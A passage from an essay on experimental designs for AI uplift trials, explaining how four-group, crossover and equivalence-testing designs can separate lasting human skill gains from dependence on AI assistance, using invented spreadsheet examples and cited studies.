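# Trial designs that separate lasting human skill gains from dependence on AI assistance

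## What an ordinary AI uplift trial measures and what it leaves out

An AI uplift trial is an experiment that measures uplift, the change in what people can do caused by access to an AI system. Researchers have run such trials in biology, programming, law, customer service and other fields, and most measure how well people perform while they still have access to the AI. A good score under those conditions doesn't show whether a person has gained a lasting skill or will do no better than before, or even worse, without the AI. Medical researchers faced a similar problem with drugs, whose benefits may outlast the treatment or end with it, and developed trial designs that vary when people start and stop treatment. The same designs can help separate lasting gains in human skill from dependence on AI assistance.

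### The usual design

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work on the same set of tasks either with an AI system or without it, then compare the two groups' results. If people chose for themselves, the keenest or most skilled might be more likely to choose the AI, and they might have done better even without it. Random assignment makes the groups roughly equal in talent, motivation and experience, and in traits that nobody thought to measure, so a difference in results too large to be luck is evidence that the AI caused it.

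The control group, the people without AI, shows how much participants would have improved anyway, since almost anybody gets better at laboratory work after two months in a laboratory. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run uplift studies. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised trials that compared access to a language model with a control group, with a median of 110 participants. The control groups differed a great deal. Some had basic internet search, while others had different software or even human experts to consult. One interviewee pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before AI coding assistants arrived. An uplift figure is always relative to what the control group used, so it means little unless that is known.

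The largest public trial of this kind on laboratory novices took place in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people with almost no laboratory training carry out difficult procedures, some of which could be used to cause harm. They recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, and gave them all a four-hour introduction to language models. They randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, both groups worked through five tasks without a teacher in 39 four-hour sessions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the researchers blocked all known AI tools on the other group's devices. The staff who judged the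 results did not know which group a sample came from, but the participants knew which group they were in.

The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues devised an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this sort by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

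A trial's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, defined by the people, the comparison, the outcome and the time. In this trial, the people were novices, the comparison was AI plus internet against internet alone, the outcome was completion of the core tasks, and the time was the eight weeks during which the AI group had access to AI models. Unaided performance is performance on a task with no AI assistance, under stated rules about other resources such as web search. Nobody observed the AI group's unaided performance, and data collection stopped on the last day of the sessions.

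Yet the trial had most of what a test of lasting skill needs. Its internet group was effectively doing active practice, working on the same kind of task for the same time without AI. A final session in which everyone worked without AI would have shown which group had learned more, although training novices in hazardous skills raises its own ethical problems.

### Three people with the same score

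In an invented example, three people each score 40 out of 100 on a skill test before using AI. After eight weeks of working with an AI assistant, each scores 80 with its help. The researchers then test them again without it.

| | Without AI, at the start | With AI, after eight weeks | Without AI, after eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 80 | 70 |
| Ben | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Carla | 40 | 80 | 25 |

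Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla perform equally well with an AI assistant. Ana has learned a great deal, Ben has learned nothing and owes all his improvement to the assistant, and Carla has lost some of the skill she once had. An ordinary uplift trial cannot distinguish them because it measures only their performance with the assistant. A larger sample does not help, because a thousand people like Ana would have the same average score as a thousand people like Carla.

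The AI's share of an assisted score depends on the task. Success in a laboratory takes some manual skill however much the AI contributes, because the person still has to handle the equipment. On a computer, the AI may do nearly all the work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices attempted eight sets of computer-based biology problems, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. However, the AI models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. In such cases, the assisted score is a poor guide to what the person knows.

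Equal scores are also hard to interpret. In the laboratory trial, the two groups completed the core tasks at about the same rate. This could mean that the AI made no difference, or that it helped people at the bench but left them less practised, and the two effects cancelled out.

Studies that measured how people performed without AI after its use have found patterns similar to Ana's, Ben's and Carla's. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) discusses several of them and proposes a way to test what people retain from AI-assisted fact-checking. In one decision-making task, AI helped people immediately, but the experimenters detected no learning or loss of skill afterwards, which is Ben's pattern. In another experiment, an AI recommended exercises, and people who saw contrastive explanations did better on their own immediately afterwards than people who saw one-sided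 ones. This hints at Ana's pattern, though the experiment compared two kinds of AI help. The closest match to Carla's pattern is an observational study of colonoscopy at several centres. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, though other things may have changed over the same period.

### Performance during practice and learning that remains

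Psychologists distinguished performance from learning long before AI assistants existed. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define performance as the temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge measurable during practice or immediately after it. Learning is the relatively permanent change that lets people later remember what they practised and use it in new situations. Decades of experiments show that each can occur without the other.

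The classic case of learning without visible performance comes from rats. In 1930 Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and a third found food only from day 11. Until then the third group made as many errors as the rats that never got food. When the food appeared, its errors dropped at once to about the level of the rats that had always been fed, because it had been learning the maze all along. Soderstrom and Bjork offer a human parallel in a newcomer to a city who learns the route to work by riding the bus every day, but doesn't show it until they have to drive. A person who works beside an AI assistant may also learn things that don't show until they work without it.

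Performance can also rise without much learning. Practising the same thing repeatedly usually improves results within the session, while spreading the practice out usually does more for long-term retention. The conditions that produce the most errors during practice are often the ones that teach the most. This is some reason to worry that a tool that mainly prevents errors will reduce learning, but an assistant can also explain a mistake or show a method that the learner would never have found. Researchers cannot settle the question by asking users, because people often judge how much they have learned by how well they perform during practice. An AI user who feels more skilled may only be noticing the effect of the assistant's help.

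Finding out what remains requires a trial that changes who has the assistant, or when. Four ideas from drug research do this:

- In a crossover trial, each person receives both conditions, in an order that chance decides.
- A washout is a gap without treatment, meant to let earlier effects fade before the next measurement.
- In a withdrawal trial, researchers take people who have been using a treatment and randomly assign them to keep it or lose it.
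- In a delayed-start trial, everyone eventually gets the treatment, but a random group gets it later.

Some of these designs are poorly suited to studying skill. In a crossover drug trial, the first drug's effects should wear off before the second drug is given, but teaching is meant to have lasting effects.

### Two uses of the word "uplift"

In AI safety work, uplift usually means an increase in people's abilities that creates or adds to a danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets one of its thresholds at AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to produce and use chemical or biological weapons. Assisted results are the right thing to measure for that purpose, because an attacker who succeeds with a chatbot's help is as dangerous as one who succeeds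 without it.

Productivity researchers use "uplift" to mean something like time saved or value added. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI and compared the hours taken. In early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI. In a later study, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error included no saving. METR thinks the later figure probably understates the benefit, because many developers now decline to take part or hold back tasks they do not want to do without AI. Developers who hate working without AI may still be perfectly able to do so, though their reluctance is easy to mistake for lost ability.

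Some researchers write about skill but measure performance with AI assistance. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) say that "real uplift" occurs when AI raises a beginner's real-world skills enough to perform a complex technical task competently, though they concede that the notion of uplift "is not well defined". In their pilot study of ten people, three of the five with AI completed the procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. The AI group had the AI throughout, so the result concerns assisted completion. The sample is also far too small to support a firm estimate.

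The word "uplift" also suggests improvement, but measured uplift can be zero or negative. Access to AI lowered the performance of METR's developers in early 2025, for example. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the neutral term "treatment effect" for this reason.

### If the tool is always there

Both fields care mostly about what people achieve with the AI at hand. For some tools that will always be available, it doesn't matter how Ana, Ben and Carla do without them. A pocket calculator is cheap, works without a network and hardly ever gives a wrong answer, and no distant company can switch it off. An accountant who has forgotten long division has lost very little. Trattner also grants that handing mental work to outside aids is often useful because it saves time and effort. When an AI tool is close to a calculator in cost, reliability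 and availability, an unaided test measures a skill that people will seldom need.

Users can lose access to many AI assistants, which run on a company's servers and stop working during an outage. The company can also withdraw a model or change what it will do. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that while a team was preparing a cybersecurity study, the same model began to refuse far more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Employers and examiners can forbid the tool. In safety work, revoking access can be useful because it lets a company stop misuse of its model, but closing an account does not remove what the person has already learned.

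*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of the risks of AI agents at work, repeats an old warning from research on automation: the more reliable a system is, the less people practise the skills they would need if it failed. Studies of pilots that Trattner cites partly support this. They found that rarely practised skills decayed in automated cockpits, especially mental skills such as navigation and recalling procedures.

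People may also need unaided skill to check what the AI produces. In the laboratory trial, the models often suggested the wrong materials for one of the tasks. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the right ones at about the same rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. The trial used models from mid-2025, and better models weaken the argument for human checking. Zhang and colleagues also found that AI alone often beat the novices using it, which weakens the argument further because a person who overrules a more accurate AI makes the result worse. Checking is a good reason to preserve unaided skill in people who know enough to catch errors, unless a machine or a second expert can check the work more reliably.

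An unaided test does not measure how well people use AI, which is also a skill that can last. An organiser of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that such trials measure a model's capability together with people's ability to use it, and that many participants may be slow to learn how. Someone who spends a year with an assistant may get worse at doing the work alone and much better at directing the assistant, but an unaided test will measure only the decline.

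## Separating current help, lasting gain and dependence with four groups

To tell Ana, Ben and Carla apart, researchers have to vary both whether people practise with AI and whether they have it during a later test. Two options at each stage make four groups. Neurologists and statisticians devised this arrangement to find out whether a drug slows a disease such as Parkinson's or only relieves its symptoms. With one extra group, it can also separate the help an AI assistant gives now from what people keep after practising with it.

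### The design in neurology

Doctors can track some diseases, such as cancer, directly. *Designs to Detect Disease Modification* (McDermott, 2022) explains that for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's they have to rely on indirect signs such as symptoms. A drug may ease the symptoms for as long as a patient takes it while the disease advances as fast as before, or it may slow the disease itself. In both cases, the treated patients are doing better than the placebo patients at the end of an ordinary trial. Skill poses the same problem, because researchers can observe only performance, which depends partly on the help available.

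*Disease modification and Neuroprotection in neurodegenerative disorders* (Cummings, 2017) describes two ways to get around this by adding a second trial period. Researchers can stop giving treated patients the drug and see whether they decline to the level of patients who never had it. If they stay above that level, the drug has probably changed the course of the disease. Alternatively, researchers can start giving the drug to the placebo patients and see whether they catch up with those who had it from the start. They should catch up if the drug only relieves symptoms, and stay behind if it slows the disease.

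*Design and analysis of two-period studies of potentially disease-modifying treatments* (McDermott, Hall and colleagues, 2002) analyses the complete two-period design, which allows both checks in one trial. The trial randomly assigns each patient to the drug or a placebo in period 1, and again in period 2. Some patients therefore take the drug throughout, some never take it, some stop halfway and some start halfway. An ordinary crossover trial has only the last two groups.

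In a trial of an AI assistant, period 1 is practice and period 2 is a test. Participants do each one either with AI or unaided. Researchers should randomise the test condition separately from the practice condition, so that people tested with AI and people tested without it have the same mix of practice histories. It is also better to tell participants their test condition only after practice, because people who expect to lose the assistant may practise differently.

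The placebo is the weakest part of the analogy. A placebo pill contains no active ingredient, but an hour of unaided practice usually teaches people something. If the people who practised unaided score higher, the AI may have damaged skills, or it may only have taught less than ordinary practice does. A fifth group, which does no practice and takes the test unaided, helps distinguish these possibilities.

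### A worked example

In an invented trial, people learn to find mistakes in spreadsheets. Before the trial, they score an average of 55 out of 100 without AI. Researchers then randomly assign them to five groups. The practice scores are averages for the practice period, and the test uses new spreadsheets of the same difficulty as those at the start. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the groups are so large that chance doesn't affect the results.

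| Practice | Score during practice | Test | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 80 | With AI | 82 |
| With AI | 80 | Unaided | 58 |
| Unaided | 60 | With AI | 80 |
| Unaided | 60 | Unaided | 65 |
| None | – | Unaided | 57 |

An ordinary uplift trial would end with the practice scores and report that AI adds 20 points. The test scores provide more information. Let Y(practice, test) be a group's average test score, with the AI "on" or "off" during the test. For example, Y(AI, off) is 58. Subtracting these averages from one another gives several quantities.

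| Quantity | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Availability effect after AI practice | Y(AI, on) − Y(AI, off) | 82 − 58 = 24 |
| Availability effect after unaided practice | Y(unaided, on) − Y(unaided, off) | 80 − 65 = 15 |
| Dependence | difference between the two availability effects | 24 − 15 = 9 |
| Lasting effect, against active practice | Y(AI, off) − Y(unaided, off) | 58 − 65 = −7 |
| Lasting effect, against no practice | Y(AI, off) − Y(none, off) | 58 − 57 = +1 |
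| Change from own baseline | Y(AI, off) − baseline | 58 − 55 = +3 |

The availability effect is the difference the assistant makes now, among people with the same history. It is 24 points for people who practised with AI and 15 points for people who practised unaided. The 15 points are help, not dependence, because people cannot have become dependent on something they did not use in practice. The 24 points therefore can't be taken as a measure of how dependent the people who practised with AI have become.

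Dependence is the remaining 9 points, the extra availability effect in people who practised with AI. It has two parts, which appear when the same four scores are put in a different order:

Dependence = [Y(AI, on) − Y(unaided, on)] + [Y(unaided, off) − Y(AI, off)]

= (82 − 80) + (65 − 58) = 2 + 7

When everyone has the assistant, the people who practised with it score 2 points higher than those who practised without it, presumably because they have learned to use it better. When nobody has it, they score 7 points lower. The original 24-point gap therefore consists of 15 points of help that anyone would get from the assistant, 2 points of better tool use and 7 points of weaker unaided skill.

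The lasting effect is the difference in later unaided performance between people who practised with AI and a named comparison group. Here, the AI group scored 7 points lower than the active practice group and 1 point higher than the no-practice group. Skill loss would mean a fall below the group's own starting level that people without AI do not show. The AI group finished 3 points above its starting level, so on average it shows no skill loss. Some individuals may still have lost skill, because an average of 58 can include a few people like Carla.

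### How to read the dependence figure

The dependence figure combines any improvement in using AI with any loss of unaided skill. If people who practised with AI became 9 points better at using it, and their unaided skill matched everyone else's, dependence would be 9 points even though nobody was worse off. Trials should report the two parts separately, because an employer might welcome better tool use but worry about weaker unaided skill.

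Even the 7 points of weaker unaided skill may come from practice that people missed while the AI did the work. Suppose the researchers had also given the assistant to people with no practice, and they had scored 80. The availability effect after no practice would then be 80 − 57 = 23 points, only one point less than after AI practice. In that case, the AI group would need the assistant about as much as beginners do, and most of its dependence relative to active practice would reflect skills it never acquired.

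The neurological designs often assume that there is no dependence of this kind. *A Mathematical Comparison of a “Randomized-Withdrawal” Clinical Trial Design* (Horton, Gutin and Hendrix, 2007), a poster from a drug company and its parent, offers a proof that withdrawing the drug and delaying its start test the same hypothesis. Its model treats symptom relief as a shift that lasts while the patient takes the drug, and a change in the disease as a change in slope, whose effect builds up over time. The proof assumes symmetry, meaning that a patient gains as much by starting the drug as they would lose by stopping it at the same point.

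That assumption does not hold in the spreadsheet trial. Having the assistant for the test raises scores by 15 points among people who practised unaided and by 24 among people who practised with it. A researcher who tested everyone without the assistant would find that those who had practised with it scored 7 points lower than those who had not, and might conclude that AI practice does harm. If everyone had the assistant for the test, the same comparison would show a 2-point advantage, and the researcher might conclude that AI practice does a little good. The 9-point difference between these two results is the dependence. With all four groups, researchers can check whether the assumption holds.

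The figure also depends on the scale. If the assistant does nearly all the work, everyone who has it will score about 80, whatever their own skill. A group that scores one point lower without the assistant will then show an availability effect almost one point larger. A maximum score similarly affects the figure, because the assistant cannot add 24 points for someone who already scores 90 out of 100. Researchers should therefore publish all the group averages as well as the differences between them.

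### Active practice or no practice

"AI practice left people 7 points worse" and "AI practice left people 1 point better" both describe the AI group's score of 58. The first compares that group with people who spent the time practising unaided, and the second with people who did not practise. Whether the result is a gain or a harm depends on which comparison group is used.

The right comparison group depends on what people would have done without the AI. Junior accountants who have an assistant check their spreadsheets would otherwise have checked them themselves, so the fair comparison is with active practice. Trattner describes the result as an opportunity cost or benefit, because it compares what people learned with AI to what they could have learned by practising without it. A shop owner who would never have opened a spreadsheet without an assistant has given up no practice, so a comparison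 with no practice is more relevant. A trial that includes both comparison groups can cover both cases.

A third possible comparison is with a person's own baseline. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) separates what people produce with AI from the change in their unaided capability, measured as the later level minus the earlier one. In the spreadsheet trial, that change is 3 points after AI practice, 10 after unaided practice and 2 after no practice. The group that did not practise may have improved because the opening test gave them a little practice. Without the other groups, a researcher might credit the AI with all 3 points. Because the groups start at the same level, comparing their changes gives the same results as before: −7 for AI practice against unaided practice and +1 against no practice.

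*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with both comparison groups. The researchers gave 2,238 people a short lesson in professional writing and randomly assigned them to rewrite a cover letter with an AI tool, rewrite it unaided, or do no practice. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI. Those who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised unaided, by 0.38 standard deviations, and than those who had not practised, by 0.47. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary.) The advantages were about as large in a second test a day later, at 0.41 and 0.46.

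In that experiment the choice of comparison group hardly mattered, because unaided practice had so little effect. A day later, the people who had practised unaided were only 0.05 standard deviations ahead of those who had not practised, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had practised for about four minutes, on one letter. A comparison group can do the same task for a similar time and still be easy to outperform. In a later experiment with 2,997 people, Lira and colleagues compared the AI tool with other kinds of help. On the final unaided test, its users were 0.46 standard deviations ahead of people who had looked up examples and tips on Google, but only 0.20 ahead of people who had received personal feedback from professional editors.

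Other trials compare AI use only with active practice. In the second experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues randomly assigned 349 people to solve 11 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and 318 people to solve the same problems without it. Both groups then solved three more problems without AI. Across this and the related experiments, with 1,222 participants in all, the AI users scored about 0.42 standard deviations lower on the unaided problems, according to Fan's summary. This is good evidence that people perform worse on their own after brief AI use than after solving the problems themselves, but it doesn't show whether the AI users would have beaten people who had done no practice problems. The second experiment included a pretest, but the researchers used its three easy one-step problems to decide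 whom to exclude, and these could not show how much each person's skill had changed.

Researchers also have to decide whether to give each group the same number of tasks or the same amount of time. Liu and colleagues gave both groups the same number of problems, while the definition of active practice used here holds time equal. The two approaches can lead to different answers because AI often makes work faster. A person with an AI assistant might finish 20 spreadsheets in an hour, while someone without one finishes 10. Comparing them after an hour each includes whatever the AI user learns from the extra 10 spreadsheets, while comparing them after 10 spreadsheets each excludes that learning but lets the AI user finish half an hour early.

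### Trattner's two estimands

Trattner proposes a pair of estimands for AI tools that help people check facts, and both fit into the same set of groups. The Epistemic Transfer Effect, or ETE, is the effect of earlier practice on later unaided judgements of claims that people have not seen before. In simplified form:

ETE(AI, comparison) = average of [later unaided score after AI practice − later unaided score after the comparison activity]

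This is another name for the lasting effect, with the conditions specified. A full statement of an ETE includes the comparison group, the delay before the test, how closely the new claims resemble the practised ones, and which other resources people may use, such as web search. It also lists any tests people took in between, since these may teach them something. In the spreadsheet trial, the matching figures are −7 and +1.

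Tool-Removal Cost, or TRC, holds people's history fixed and changes only whether they have the tool now:

TRC(AI) = average of [score with the tool − score without it], among people who practised with AI

In the spreadsheet trial, TRC is 24 points. Trattner warns that, despite its name, TRC measures neither skill loss nor psychological dependence. The same TRC can result from a high assisted score or a low unaided one. If a better model raised the assisted score from 82 to 90, TRC would rise from 24 to 32 even though the participants had not changed. Trattner therefore recommends publishing the assisted and unaided averages alongside TRC.

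Trattner's protocol includes AI practice, active practice and a group that does an unrelated activity for the same length of time. It randomly switches the tool on or off during an immediate test, but only for people who practised with AI. It therefore lacks the group that scored 80 in the spreadsheet trial, which practised unaided and was tested with the tool. Without that score, researchers in the spreadsheet trial would have known that the assistant made a 24-point difference to people who had practised with it, but not that it made a 15-point difference to those who had practised unaided, so they could not have calculated dependence.

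Researchers measure TRC with a test immediately after practice and ETE with a delayed test, for example one or two weeks later. The split of 24 into 15, 2 and 7 holds only if all four groups take equivalent tests at the same time. If researchers run both tests, the immediate one adds to people's experience, because those who take it with the tool get another session of AI use. Trattner proposes randomly excusing some people in every practice group from the immediate test and using their delayed scores to measure the effect of practice alone.

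### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Real trials are small enough for chance to affect their results, so they give a range of plausible values for each difference. Suppose a small version of the spreadsheet trial found the AI group 7 points behind active practice, with a 95% confidence interval from −16 to +2. The difference is not statistically significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a 16-point loss. A report that AI practice "had no effect on unaided skill" would be wrong, since the data fit serious harm better than they fit no effect.

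To show that two groups are equivalent, researchers must first set the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. If they choose 5 points, the margins run from −5 to +5. The standard equivalence test, which Trattner recommends, requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside those margins. An estimate of +1 with an interval from −2 to +4 passes. The same estimate with an interval from −8 to +10 fails, which leaves the question of equivalence unresolved. Trattner's own experiment comparing two AI interfaces, with margins of five percentage points, also failed the test and left the question unresolved.

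Drug researchers have often made this mistake. *A review of clinical trial designs used to detect a disease-modifying effect* (McGhee, Ritchie and colleagues, 2016) covers 128 trials of drugs for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. In 20 of the 44 Parkinson's trials, researchers stopped the drug and measured patients again after a washout, or planned to. If patients had not worsened significantly, researchers generally took this as a sign that the drug had changed the disease itself. Small, imprecise trials are the most likely to pass this test, because they seldom detect any worsening. For this and other reasons, including missing data, McGhee and colleagues concluded that none of the trials had convincingly shown a change in the disease.

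The same error is easy to make in AI trials. Fan describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students, some of whom practised with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints instead of solutions. On a later exam without AI, these students showed no statistically detectable deficit compared with students who had never had the tutor. Fan concludes that the result suggests, but does not establish, that a tutor's design can reduce the harm to learning. Showing that the hints made the tutor harmless would require a confidence interval that excludes any deficit large enough to matter.

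The margins are a matter of judgement. In *What should convince a clinician of disease modification in Alzheimer's disease*, Hazan, Liu and Howard (2026) call a similar threshold in drug trials arbitrary. Under that threshold, an early advantage counts as lasting if at least half of it remains. A five-point margin for spreadsheet skills could be criticised for the same reason. Fixing the margin before the results arrive at least stops researchers from choosing one that suits their conclusion.

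### Reading the two results together

Trattner combines TRC and ETE in a table with nine outcomes. The rows show whether the tool helps at the moment of use, and the columns show how people who practised with it later perform unaided, relative to a named comparison group. In plainer words, the table looks like this:

| | Later unaided score is lower | Later unaided scores are equivalent | Later unaided score is higher |
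|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool helps now** | Help now, less skill later | Help now, same skill later ("verification on loan") | Help now, more skill later |
| **Tool makes no material difference now** | No help now, less skill later | No material difference now or later | No help now, more skill later |
| **Tool does harm now** | Harm now, less skill later | Harm now, same skill later | Harm now, more skill later |

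A good tutor may end up in the middle-right cell by teaching a pupil so well that further help adds nothing. The bottom row matters for assistants that make mistakes, because bad advice lowers people's scores while they follow it, though they might still learn from catching the errors.

With margins of 5 points and precise estimates, the spreadsheet trial belongs in the top row because the assistant adds 24 points. The difference of −7 from active practice puts it in the left column, while the difference of +1 from no practice puts it in the middle column. Trattner calls this middle cell "verification on loan": people perform better while they have the tool, and afterwards perform about as well as if they had not practised. Trattner also gives an invented example in which the tool adds 20 points while it is on, and people later score 70% after AI practice, 70% after active practice and 60%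 after no practice. The skill is on loan when compared with active practice, but changing the comparison to no practice moves the result one column to the right, to a real gain of 10 points. A skill can therefore count as on loan even when people have learned a good deal, provided that the comparison group learned just as much.

Researchers can assign a trial to one of the nine cells only if the confidence intervals for both TRC and ETE support it. If either interval crosses a margin, the outcome is unresolved. Researchers also have to allow for the chance of error in both results at once, so they need more participants than a simple test of whether AI helps would require.

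The table does not include people's own baselines, so the left-hand column combines people like Carla, who can do less than before they started, with people who improved, but by less than they would have through ordinary practice. The AI group in the spreadsheet trial belongs to the second group, since it finished 3 points above where it began but 7 points behind active practice. Telling the two groups apart requires an unaided test before practice starts, with questions as hard as those in the final test. If the final questions are harder, people who have learned something can appear to have lost skill, while easier questions can make a real loss look like progress.

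## Crossover trials and the problem of carryover

A crossover trial uses only two of the four groups, one that works with AI and then unaided, and one that works unaided and then with AI. Drug researchers like this design because each patient takes both treatments and can be compared with themselves, so the trial can usually be much smaller. But carryover, any effect of the first condition that lasts into the second, can bias the result. When the treatment is an AI assistant, carryover includes whatever people learned, or failed to learn, while using it.

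### Estimating the AI's effect from two orders

In the spreadsheet trial, count the practice session as period 1 and the test as period 2. The two groups that switch have these average scores:

| Order | Period 1 | Period 2 | AI score minus unaided score | Sum of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, then unaided | 80 | 58 | 22 | 138 |
| Unaided, then AI | 60 | 80 | 20 | 140 |

The crossover estimate of the AI's effect is the average of the two differences, (22 + 20) ÷ 2 = 21 points. If everyone would have improved between the periods anyway, that improvement cancels out because the groups use the AI in opposite orders, so it raises the unaided score in one group and the AI score in the other. Differences in talent also cancel out, because someone who scores 10 points above average in both periods has the same difference between their two scores as anyone else.

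Koner (2024), in *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials*, sets out the standard model, which treats each score as a sum of separate parts:

Score = overall average + period + condition + carryover + person + chance

Carryover is zero in period 1. Let τ be the effect of having AI rather than working unaided, and let λ be the carryover left by AI minus the carryover left by unaided work. On average, the differences within each person are then:

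AI first: τ − (change between periods) − carryover from AI

Unaided first: τ + (change between periods) + carryover from unaided work

Averaging the two lines gives τ − λ/2, so the crossover estimate is correct only if λ is zero. Carryover does not bias the estimate if it is the same after both conditions, as Penn State's *Disadvantages*, a page of teaching notes on crossover designs, explains. If an hour of either kind of practice raised everyone's score by 5 points, those points would count as part of the change between periods.

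To estimate λ, researchers add each person's two scores together. Everyone has had one period with AI and one without, so the two groups' average sums should differ only because of carryover. Here λ = 138 − 140 = −2. Carryover cannot affect period 1, so the scores from that period alone give a separate estimate of τ, 80 − 60 = 20. The estimates are consistent, since 20 − (−2)/2 = 21. A researcher who had only these two groups would probably conclude that practising with AI had almost no lasting effect.

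### How a 7-point difference shrinks to 2

The full trial showed otherwise, because AI practice left people's unaided scores 7 points behind those of the active practice group. The crossover misses most of this because its model assumes that AI adds the same number of points in both periods. In fact it added 20 points during practice but only 15 at the test for people who had practised unaided, perhaps because they had improved and needed less help. Statisticians call such a change a treatment-by-period interaction. It lowers the sum for the unaided-first group by 5 points, which hides 5 of the 7:

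−7 + (20 − 15) = −2

Recruiting more people into the same two groups would not help. The missing score is that of people who practised unaided and were still unaided at the test. Without it, a researcher can only guess, and very different guesses fit the four observed averages equally well:

| Guess at the missing score | Carryover into unaided work | AI's effect in period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58 − 50 = +8 | 80 − 50 = 30 |
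| 58 | 58 − 58 = 0 | 80 − 58 = 22 |
| 60 | 58 − 60 = −2 | 80 − 60 = 20 |
| 65 (the true score) | 58 − 65 = −7 | 80 − 65 = 15 |

The standard model leads to the third row because it treats the AI's effect as constant at 20. Koner points out that four averages leave three differences to explain, and the period and the treatment account for two of them. The third could be carryover, an interaction or a mixture of the two, and data from two sequences are not enough to tell which.

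Shi and Ye (2023), in *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials*, use two carryover terms instead of assuming a constant effect. One is the effect of earlier treatment on people who are now untreated, and the other is its effect on people who are now treated. In the spreadsheet trial these are 58 − 65 = −7 and 82 − 80 = +2, and the difference between them is the 9 points of dependence. A crossover cannot estimate either term because it does not produce the 65 or the 82.

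These terms also show the direction of the error. Shi and Ye compare the crossover estimate with the average of two effects, the period 1 difference and the period 2 difference between people who were treated throughout and people who were never treated. Here those are 20 and 82 − 65 = 17, which average 18.5, so the crossover estimate of 21 is 2.5 points too high. In drug trials the estimate is usually too low, because some of the drug's benefit lasts into the placebo period and makes the placebo look better. An assistant that teaches people something lasting will look less useful for the same reason. If an assistant instead leaves people less skilled than ordinary practice would have, their later unaided work will be worse, and a crossover may count the difference as a benefit of the assistant.

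### The two-stage procedure

For years, statisticians thought they could protect a crossover trial by first testing for carryover. Grizzle proposed a two-stage procedure for this in 1965. Researchers first compare the two groups' sums. If the sums do not differ significantly, they use the within-person differences from both periods. If the sums do differ significantly, they discard period 2 and compare the two groups in period 1, as in an ordinary trial.

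The carryover test is very imprecise because it uses the sum of each person's two scores, which includes their general ability twice. Researchers estimate the treatment effect from the difference between the scores, which cancels general ability out. *Crossover trials*, a textbook chapter, describes a trial of a bed-wetting drug in 29 children, who each took the drug for two weeks and a placebo for two weeks. The drug gave them about 2.0 extra dry nights, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 3.3. The estimate of carryover was −3.2 nights, with an interval from −8.2 to 1.8. Although this estimate was not significant, the data were compatible with carryover about four times as large as the drug's benefit. Grizzle knew that the test was weak and recommended a more lenient 10% significance threshold.

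In 1989 Freeman showed that the procedure as a whole produces too many false positives, even without carryover. Carryover makes the problem much worse. Larger trials do not solve it, because less carryover is then enough to raise the error rate. Freeman judged the procedure "too potentially misleading to be of practical use".

In *Testing Times*, the statistician Stephen Senn (2020) simulated 1,000 crossover trials, each with 24 patients, in which the two treatments were equally good and left no carryover. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 trials should have shown a difference by chance. The ordinary crossover analysis found a difference in 50 trials, the comparison of period 1 alone found a difference in 53, and the two-stage procedure found a difference in 91. The carryover test gave a false alarm in 99 trials, and the period 1 comparison then found a difference between the treatments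 in 48 of those, an error rate of almost half instead of the intended 5%.

This happens because the sums can differ through either carryover or chance in the random assignment. Suppose chance puts more of the talented people into the group that gets AI first. That group will have higher sums, which look like carryover. The researchers then discard the within-person comparison, which the imbalance in talent could not have affected, and compare the groups in period 1, where the imbalance makes the AI look better than it is.

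*Large-Sample Confidence Intervals for the Treatment Difference in a Two-Period Crossover Trial* (2008) reports that statisticians had widely accepted Freeman's conclusion by then. Yet Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, reports that researchers were still using the procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's conclusion, and repeats that they should stop. In the spreadsheet trial, the procedure would also have failed for a simpler reason. A carryover estimate of −2 would probably not have been significant, so researchers would have used the estimate of 21 and never suspected the 7-point difference.

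### Why modest carryover may not matter for drugs

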